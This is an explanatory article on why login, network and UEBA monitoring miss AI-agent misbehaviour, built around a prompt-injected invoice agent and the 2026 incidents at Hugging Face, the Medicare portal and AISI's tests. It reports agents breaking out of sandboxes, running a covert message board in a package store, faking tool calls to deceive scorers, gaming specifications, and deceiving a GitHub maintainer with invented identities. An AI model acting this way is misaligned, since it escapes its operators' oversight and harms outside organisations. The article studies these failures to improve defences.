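# Behavioural monitoring of AI systems compared with network and login monitoring

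## What login and network monitoring record, and what an AI agent does

Behavioural monitoring of AI systems means recording what an AI system does with data, in what steps and under which command, and checking whether that fits the task. It matters mainly for AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a mailbox or a payment program, to carry out a task over several steps. Companies give agents accounts and permissions much as they do with staff, and an agent that does the wrong thing often does it from its own account, with approved tools.

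Most large organisations already monitor logins, account use, network traffic and the health of machines. This older kind of monitoring was designed mainly to detect intruders, and it does that well. How much it can show about an AI agent, which has authorised access, depends on what its sensors record.

### What the conventional sensors write down

An authentication log records each attempt to log in, so it shows which account logged in to which machine and when. A Windows computer writes event 4624 when it opens a session for an account, according to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*. A wrong password or an unknown user name produces event 4625 instead, according to Microsoft's *Audit logon events*.

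Network flow records resemble an itemised phone bill. A sample in AWS's *Flow log record examples*, published by Amazon's cloud business, is a single line of fourteen values. These are the ones that matter here, with labels:

| From | To | Protocol | Packets | Bytes | Start to end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172.31.16.139, port 20641 | 172.31.16.21, port 22 | TCP | 20 | 4,249 | 60 seconds | Accepted |

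Port 22 is the standard port for SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, and the outcome means that the network rules let the traffic through. The record therefore shows which machines exchanged data, how much they exchanged, and whether the rules allowed it, but not what the data contained.

Intrusion detection systems also analyse what they record for signs of an attack. The standard reference is still the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a draft revision in 2012 and later retired the draft. The simplest detection method compares each packet or log entry with a list of signatures, which are patterns of known threats. One example in the guide is a signature for an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe.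 If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches.

Data loss prevention software checks data leaving the organisation for recognisably sensitive material. A typical entry (invented here) would read: outgoing email, account m.keller, attachment with 500 card numbers, blocked.

All these entries usually go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and raises alerts by rule or correlation. A rule can check whether several entries together match a pattern that someone defined in advance. For example, it might raise the alert "possible password guessing" after ten failed logons and one success from the same address within five minutes.

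User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) compares an account or device with its own past or with its peers, so it needs no such pattern. Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer at the UEBA vendor Exabeam, told Computer Weekly in the interview *Exabeam* that a thief with valid credentials may get past the firewall, but the software can detect that the user logs in from another place, on another computer, or opens different files than yesterday. Another Exabeam executive writes in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that the baseline, the record of normal activity, includes the systems a person uses, login patterns, data usage, administrative actions and calls to other programs.

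The arithmetic behind a baseline can be simple. If an account sends an average of 40 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of three standard deviations above the average raises an alert when it sends more than 70. A real product combines many such measures into one score for how unusual the activity is for that account. An entry might read "m.keller, 03:10, first access to the payroll folder, usual hours 08:00 to 18:00, risk 82 out of 100".

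### The assumption that misuse looks abnormal

Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) is the classic statement of this idea. Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, quotes her premise that "exploitation of a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system". She concluded that abnormal patterns of use could reveal security violations. Over the next two decades, researchers built systems that compiled statistical profiles of normal use and looked for departures from them.

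NIST's description of anomaly detection rests on the same premise. The software builds a profile of typical activity over a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks, and then compares new activity with it. If web traffic normally uses 13% of the bandwidth at the network border during working hours and suddenly uses far more, the software alerts an administrator. The method's main advantage is that it can detect attacks nobody has seen before.

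The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes several weaknesses that are relevant to monitoring agents. A large file transfer that happens once a month may not occur during the training period, and may then set off an alarm although it is harmless. A profile that updates itself will absorb bad behaviour if an attacker increases it slowly enough. Signature matching does not track earlier requests, so it misses an attack made of several events if none of them alone gives a clear indication. Stateful protocol analysis, a third method, does follow sequences and can detect, for instance, a file-transfer command issued before the user has logged in. But it only checks whether commands follow the protocol's rules, so it misses attacks that stay within them.

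An experiment by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, shows how badly the premise can fail. In *Obey My Logs! AI-Powered Compromised Credential Detection*, an engineer summarised everything a user did after logging on in a short text, converted the text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and measured its similarity to the nearest past session, with 1 for identical behaviour and 0 for unrelated behaviour. He then staged an attack with tools that Windows administrators use every day. The attack scored about 0.97 against a real, harmless session by an administrator, and the detector missed it. After he rewrote the summary to put new commands, machine-like speed and odd process structures first, the score fell to 0.9151, just below the alarm threshold of 0.92. The evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence for the fix, because he set the threshold by trial and error on his own data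 and reports only synthetic attacks.

Denning's premise has another gap when applied to agents, because it concerns exploiting a vulnerability in the monitored system. If someone steers an agent with a cleverly worded document, the vulnerability is in the language model, and the finance program receives a well-formed request from an account authorised to make it.

### An agent and its invoice

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning, which pursues loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. The model requests an action, the program around it carries out the action and returns the result,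 and the model uses that result to choose its next request.

A tool call is a request an agent makes to a program, database or service, together with its arguments and result. A run is everything the agent does to carry out one command. A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in a run.

In an invented example, a company's accounts department has an AI agent, and a clerk tells it to pay the Northgate Paper invoice that came in that morning. In a normal run, the agent makes four tool calls and writes a report, and the finance program sends the money once a manager approves the draft. In the faulty run, the invoice contains an extra sentence in small print that Northgate Paper did not write. It is addressed to "automated processing" and states that the supplier has changed banks and that the register needs the new account number before payment.

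| Normal run | Faulty run |
|---|---|
| Read the message with the invoice for €2,480 | The same call; the text now includes the planted sentence |
| Look up Northgate Paper in the supplier register; its account ends in 3310 | The same |
| (no step) | Change the account in the register to one that ends in 9027 |
| Draft a payment of €2,480 to the registered account | The same call, but the registered account is now 9027 |
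| Ask the manager for approval | The same; the request shows supplier, invoice number and amount |
| Report to the clerk that the payment is ready | The same sentence, with no mention of the change |

The planted sentence is a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Wilson calls this indirect prompt injection, because the text does not come from the user, and regards it as the insidious form. The agent could change the register because the company had given it write access to keep addresses and contact names up to date. Until somebody notices, every later payment to Northgate Paper also goes to the wrong account.

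### The faulty run in the conventional logs

Each sensor does its job during this run.

| Sensor | What it records | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication log | The agent's account opens sessions on the mail server and the finance program | Valid credentials, the usual machines |
| Network flow log | Small accepted exchanges between the agent's server and the systems it always uses | The register change adds one short request |
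| Intrusion detection | Nothing | The invoice carries no malware and every request is well formed |
| Data loss prevention | Nothing | No sensitive file leaves the company |
| SIEM | The entries above, in order of time | No failed logons, and no rule that joins the rest |
| UEBA | One more write to the register than on a quiet day | The account writes to the register on other days too |

One objection to this table is that the finance program keeps its own audit log, and a company that has suffered invoice fraud may well have a SIEM rule that fires whenever anyone edits a supplier's bank details. Such a rule would catch this run, but it exists only because somebody foresaw the misuse of this particular field, and an agent with twenty tools can do harm through many others. The rule would also fire on every genuine change of bank, so a person would have to check whether each change was legitimate.

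Sellers of monitoring software describe the problem in much the same terms. *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect* (Willbanks, 2026), an article for Exabeam, argues that each of an agent's actions can look legitimate on its own, and that rules and short correlation windows miss the risk that builds up over a sequence. Exabeam sells a product that evaluates behaviour over time, and the article offers no measurements. The six agencies, which have no such product to sell, make a similar point with an invented scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments, while the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

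*The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, which Sharad wrote for Splunk, also a seller, usefully separates three questions: who acted, whether the actor had permission, and whether anyone would have expected the action. Authentication logs address the first question, and access rules address the second.

Identifying an agent in login records takes some work. Microsoft's directory service, Entra, files some agent activity under ordinary user events and some under application events, so an analyst has to check a field named agentType to tell that an agent was involved. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that monitoring rules written before that field had agent values do not recognise those values.

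UEBA can show whether an action is usual for an account, but what matters is whether the action belongs to the current task. Writing to the supplier register is usual for the invoice agent, but a command to pay an invoice does not call for it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the right response to the same request depends on what the agent is for. An agent that works for a security team may properly analyse a text that contains a prompt injection, whereas a travel-planning agent should never follow that text.

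Baselines drawn from people fit agents poorly. Agents routinely work at three in the morning, which would be suspicious in an accountant, as the Exabeam executive in TechRadar points out. An agent may also call dozens of services within seconds. Splunk's experimental detector had a second rule, which raised an alarm when a session's similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.99, on the assumption that people never do a complex task exactly the same way twice. An agent that handles invoices all day could trigger that alarm by working correctly. Sellers disagree about whether UEBA makers can simply extend it to agents.

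The logs do not link the user's command to the agent's action. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), engineers at the taxi and delivery company Uber, built a detection system for agents on employees' computers. In *ADR*, they observe that conventional monitoring software records that a program wrote a file, but not the user's prompt that led to it, the agent's reasoning or the tools it called. Their sensor collects all three, along with the configuration of the available tools. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads secret login keys and then contacts a web address, the mismatch is plain from this record. The sensor gathers data once an hour, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to stopping a payment.

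*AgentSight* (2025) explains that the link is hard to reconstruct from the operating system's records because an agent may start command shells, download scripts or run compilers that nobody knew of in advance, and its activity is hard to pick out from everything else happening on the machine. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) adds that SIEM and UEBA rely on evidence of events that have already happened, such as a failed login or a file write, while the instruction that misdirects an agent can be read beforehand.

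### Four ways to the same wrong step

The agent could have changed the bank details without any attacker being involved. Each possible cause needs a different remedy, even though the tool call in the trace may be identical.

The agent may have made an error, such as confusing Northgate Paper with Northgate Packaging and copying the wrong number. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that language models often make mistakes and make up plausible information to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the example, the cause is prompt injection.

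The harm could also come from the user, for example if the clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice and switch the account to a friend's. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Finally, the agent may have taken a shortcut. If the finance program rejects a draft because the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the register, the agent can clear the error by editing the register. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

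A check that compares the agent's actions with its commands would, in principle, find the error, the injection and the shortcut. It would miss the case of the harmful clerk, because the agent did exactly what he commanded. To guard against him, the company needs a conventional permission rule that sets who may order a change of bank details.

### What conventional monitoring does catch

Login and network monitoring are still needed, because stolen credentials remain one of the main ways into a network. Splunk's engineer cites three industry reports from 2025. Cisco Talos found valid credentials in over half of the incidents it handled in one quarter, Verizon attributed 22% of confirmed breaches to credential abuse, and Mandiant counted stolen credentials as the way in for 16% of intrusions. The figures differ partly because the companies counted different things. If a thief copies the invoice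 agent's access key and uses it from a rented server abroad, the authentication log shows a new address, which is the kind of deviation UEBA is designed to detect.

Intrusion detection also picks up scanning, in which a program tries many machines or ports to find an opening. Flow analysis finds floods of traffic, worms, and machines that suddenly start offering services to other machines. An agent that starts to probe the internal network, or to send data to a destination the company has never dealt with, can set off the same alarms as a human intruder. An alarm helps only if somebody responds. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, real alerts fired, but nobody acted on them.

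### How to measure a detector

Three numbers describe how well any of these detectors works. Recall is the share of harmful runs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful. With *TP* for harmful runs flagged, *FN* for harmful runs missed, *FP* for harmless runs flagged and *TN* for harmless runs left alone:

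- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)
- false positive rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*)
- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

Uber's test set has 42 harmful and 260 harmless tasks. The system that Li and colleagues built flagged 28 of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones, giving it a recall of 67%, a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100%. The rival method with the most false positives flagged 40 harmless tasks, a rate of about 15%.

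A more sensitive setting usually raises recall but lowers precision, because it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. Uber's system handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 are harmful, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It then flags 9 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 8%, and analysts spend most of their time on false alarms. At a false positive rate of 15%, they would face about 1,500 false alarms a day. Even a perfect score on 260 harmless tasks doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would have about a one in fourteen chance of raising no false alarms on them.

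## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: which alerts fired

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's conventional monitoring had raised alerts about agents in the same kind of test on 27 June and 5 July, and responders investigated both. Nobody linked the break-in to OpenAI until 20 July.

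The fullest chronology is in a technical report published in August 2026 by OpenAI, whose own monitoring is in question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's trace and the reasoning text it wrote along the way. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed late.

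### The test and the package store

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data that proves success. OpenAI ran the test in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full hacking ability.

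The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents needed to install software. OpenAI therefore gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside on request. Many of the sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

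### From the first note to the last alert

Agents began misusing the package store well before the summer's ExploitGym runs. In the first known case, on 20 April, an agent wrote its own file to the store. On 12 May, during a training run, another agent could not find a protein database file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential already let them write to the store.

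By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed in its account.

| Signal in 2026 | What raised it | What responders concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
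| About 26 May | An internal team's observation | OpenAI does not state it | No action mentioned |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep | An ExploitGym run was using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert after the package store had failed | Somebody had gained administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
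| 19 July | A cybersecurity tool detected unusual identity-related API calls | The calls came from an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | OpenAI began to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI found and reported to Hugging Face | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocked the test and cut the store off from the sandboxes |

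Network monitoring routinely detects port sweeps, which are a form of scanning. The responders on 27 June also got the diagnosis largely right. They identified the message board and recognised that the store was being used as a route elsewhere. OpenAI gives no reason for letting the run continue. A plausible inference is that it did so because ExploitGym is a hacking test, where port sweeps by agents are expected.

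The agents had already used another flaw, on the evening of 26 June, to turn the shared credential into administrator rights and create two administrator accounts. On 29 June they used a plug-in to run their first commands inside the store.

The alert on 5 July was a service-health alarm, which fired because the agents had used the store so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July. The responders who came to repair the store found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and the plug-ins. They took the store offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

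The rebuilt store went online early on 6 July, and the agents had a new message board in it by the afternoon of 8 July. They had previously written their messages in files, but now they put them in folder names. They also reached the internet again that day, using different flaws.

OpenAI lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July. In those two weeks the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet, shared them on the board and attacked the company. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July they first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of its clusters, which are groups of linked servers.

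The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this attack contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took control of the machine that ran the package store.

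Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It made contact again on 20 July because its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records.

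The first alert at OpenAI came eight days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data, and it was about something else.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly detection collects security telemetry (log entries and measurements from its systems), and a language model separates likely threats from routine activity. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by correlating several of these signals. It therefore used much the same data as a SIEM system, but a language model did part of the work that rules and analysts usually do.

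The disclosure gives no time for the first alarm. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut off access. The worst of the attack had happened over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

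Hugging Face later published a much longer chronology. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, describes a weaker performance than the first disclosure suggests. Several layers of monitoring, including the SIEM system, produced signals, but nobody raised their priority and nothing combined them while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous forged requests over several days and nobody reacted. Kaspersky, which sells security products, writes that SIEM systems often classify blocked attempts as merely informational. That's understandable for a single blocked request, but a long series shows that somebody keeps trying.

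Language models also did most of the analysis afterwards. Hugging Face's analysis agents took hours to reconstruct the sequence from a log of more than 17,000 events, which would usually have taken people days. The company first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine that they had taken over as a base, and then matched them with its own platform logs (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The best record of the attack was thus close to a trace of the agents' actions, and Hugging Face obtained it only in the course of its countermeasures. Its platform logs were harder to use because the agents had scrambled their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the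 logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode the traffic.

### Was conventional monitoring blind?

The dates suggest that during one period conventional monitoring could not detect the behaviour that mattered, and that during another it detected enough, but people misjudged the signals or did not pass them on.

The first reading fits the period from 20 April until late May well. An agent that posted a note used a valid credential on a server it was supposed to use, so its activity would have looked as normal in the authentication and flow logs as the invoice agent's faulty run. This is an inference from how such sensors work, because OpenAI has not published the logs, but nothing in its account suggests that any of these sensors raised an alarm about the notes.

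The shared credential made the logs less useful, because when many sandboxes log in as the same user, an entry with that user's name does not identify the agent responsible. It also made UEBA less effective, because one agent that suddenly starts posting notes does not stand out from the combined activity of all the agents on the account. The network address might still have identified a sandbox, but somebody would have had to match it with a short-lived test run.

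The outside investigators used the transcripts to work out who had written the messages on the board. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the actions that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The agents also had trouble telling which of them had written a message. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

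Removing the shared credential in July did not close the channel. Wijk and colleagues report that agents could create the folders on the new board with the minimal permissions needed to install a package. A stricter access rule might have stopped this, but a monitor that only checked whether each action was permitted would have flagged nothing.

The second blind period ran from 8 July to the alert on 19 July. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board up to 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their requests left through the package store or outside machines, and they logged in with real users' credentials. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers through public datasets and other well-known services. As noze points out, a monitor that checks the reputation of web addresses would not flag these.

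Some of the agents' activity in this period was detectable in principle. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. An alert for every new administrator account is one of the most common SIEM rules, but OpenAI mentions no such alert for these accounts or the two from 26 June. Alerts for blocked attempts are also common, and OpenAI mentions none for the attempts blocked in this period. On 6 July the rebuilt store rejected three requests for outside pages, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found a way around them. Elastic, another seller of monitoring software, claims that its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. It made the claim after the details of the attack had become public, so the claim is evidence that the behaviour was of familiar kinds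 and little more.

### Or did people see enough?

The second reading is much stronger for the period from 26 May to 7 July. One team had seen the board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, fourteen days before the break-in at Hugging Face, on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were passing messages to each other and using the package store to get further into the network. On 5 July, responders knew that the agents had taken over the store.

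On 27 June, a person already had the right facts and judged that the run could continue, so better detection was not needed. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since set rules for when staff must escalate an alert and who may stop a run.

The on-call staff saw one alert about a test in which attacks are normal, and there was no outside victim yet. Many responders would probably have made the same decision. The 7 July decision to resume the tests is harder to defend, because by then the agents had caused an outage and taken over a server that was supposed to help contain them.

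OpenAI also treated the incident as a software flaw when making repairs. It reported the flaw to the maker of Artifactory, blocked the route and rebuilt the server, which is standard practice after an intrusion. This can work against a human intruder, who then has to find another way in. But here the same kinds of agents resumed the same test in the rebuilt environment, and some of their tasks were impossible. No sensor measured whether the agents were still talking to each other, so the lack of alerts after the repair looked like success.

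I would be wrong to conclude that stopping the run in June would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the board. It later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on. A later run with the same model could well have produced the same behaviour.

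### What checks on data and steps would have registered

OpenAI does not describe any checks on data flow or the order of steps in this environment, so any account of what such checks would have found is inference.

The simplest check is to raise an alert whenever a sandboxed agent writes to the package store. Agents should only need to fetch software from the store, and leaving a note there requires writing to it. This rule could have fired on 20 April, 68 days before the port-sweep alert, and again on 12 May. It could also have fired on 8 July, when the agents began to create folders, because creating a folder is a write.

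Such a rule is harder to build than it sounds, because Artifactory saves a copy of each package it fetches, so normal use also fills the store with new files. The rule would have to separate files that the store saved in response to a download from files and folders that an agent created. It would still miss some messages. On 8 July, before the main board existed, agents were already communicating by requesting web pages with invented names, which the store then recorded for others to find. A rule that looks for writes would classify these requests as downloads.

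A more thorough check would track the information. The runs were supposed to be isolated from each other, so text from one run should not have appeared in another. If text were labelled with the run it came from, a monitor could raise an alert as soon as another run read it, however the first run had stored it.

The agents' steps also came in an unusual order. An agent that needs a package normally requests it, installs it and continues with its task. Agents using the message board instead listed a folder's contents, created an entry with a long name and came back to check for replies. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages this way, not counting files. A monitor that compared agents' steps with the usual sequence would have had many deviations to report.

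A behavioural monitor would have needed an example of the usual sequence that was free of misuse. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, some 1.2 million of which belonged to messages or files that agents had sent each other. Wijk and colleagues estimate from an initial inspection that less than 5% of the remaining 18.8 million came from legitimate use. A monitor that learned its baseline from this traffic would have treated the misuse as normal. A written rule about what the store is for would have avoided that problem.

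The Hugging Face servers that the agents took over normally read a dataset and prepare it for display. From 11 July, some of these servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A data-flow check could have detected internal credentials being sent to the public dataset, although the agents' encryption would have hidden them from software that only searches for recognisable secrets.

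Any check on an agent's steps depends on an accurate record of them, and these agents tried hard to falsify theirs. They assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. Some found a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with such false tool calls, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

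OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may use different definitions of affecting a log. A log can accurately record the command an agent submitted and the answer it received even if the machine ran something else in between. A monitor that relied on that log would still be misled about what had happened. The preparations for the trick appeared in the transcripts, so a reviewer could have caught the agents at that earlier stage.

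### OpenAI's test in hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether tools it already had would have caught the agents, including the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding product. When a Codex agent requests an action that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the request before the action runs and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of the runs involved in the attack and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

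The result makes sense, since breaking into another company's servers is blatant misbehaviour. But it is weak evidence that the reviewer would have prevented the incident. OpenAI chose the runs knowing they contained an attack, and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI does not report the number of runs or the exact share of actions flagged, so outsiders cannot calculate the recall.

It also gives no false positive rate. OpenAI has reviewed millions of runs since the incident, and at that scale even a low rate could produce so many false alarms that staff miss the true ones. The on-call staff on 27 June had only one alert to review, which was a true alarm.

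The reviewer might also have missed the messages on the July board, where the agents organised the attack on Hugging Face, even if it caught the attack itself. It examines actions that need elevated permissions, but the agents could post on the board with the permissions for installing a package. OpenAI does not report whether the reviewer flagged any of the messages.

A replay of old runs also cannot show how the agents would have adapted to a reviewer that blocked their actions. They might have given up, or they might have looked for ways around it, as they did with the network controls. In the recorded runs, they were trying to deceive a scorer they had imagined from a research paper, and OpenAI's set-up did not check transcripts in that way.

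OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reads an agent's reasoning text as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible too, because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" before it posted its first message. However, OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, and they may work less well on attacks it hasn't studied.

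Nobody outside the company has checked either claim. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include the effectiveness of the safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that would examine, among other things, whether a developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the root causes. A convincing test would use runs that OpenAI had not selected, include many harmless ones, and let outsiders count the false alarms.

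Even if the claim is right, the warning would have come a little more than a day before the break-in. The port-sweep alert gave OpenAI two weeks' warning, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue.

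## Two incidents on outside systems: the Medicare portal and the UK AI Security Institute's tests

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's alerts came from its own systems, and one fired because the agents had overloaded a server. An agent that misbehaves only on somebody else's website may not disturb any systems belonging to its operator, the organisation that runs it. The website's owner has a record of the requests it received, while the operator has the command and the trace. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, the operator took about three days in one case and up to 54 days in the other to notice what its agents had done.

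### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency Services Australia runs this website, which holds aggregated figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the time as about 4 to 5 am in eastern Australia. Its chronology draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament on 23 November. Other accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still that day in Europe and America.

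OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the non-public files | 0 |
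| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

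OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's entry for 12 August does not state what led the reviewers to this run. It also does not give the day they found it, so 54 days is an upper limit on the time to detection. OpenAI then took another 29 days to inform the agency, a delay unrelated to detection.

Services Australia learned of the access from OpenAI's email, which had gone to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's analysts did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, although the email had described it. The chronology contains no alert on the Australian side before the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent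 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it gave agents running on seven different models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

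In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had both kinds of record, because it monitored the traffic leaving its research systems and kept a transcript of every run. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

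That hour was the time taken to respond. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took about three days. According to Willison (2026), the technical report's timeline of the most serious run alone covers 34.5 hours. AISI concedes that its general monitoring found the traffic "after the fact", and that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

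A member of the public noticed part of the activity without access to AISI's transcripts or other records. They suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned on GitHub that it was malware. The agent was still running at that point, since it posted a denial and then used a second account to back itself up. This person therefore recognised the attack before AISI had stopped it, and possibly before AISI knew about it, but could not have told from the code that it came from a government test.

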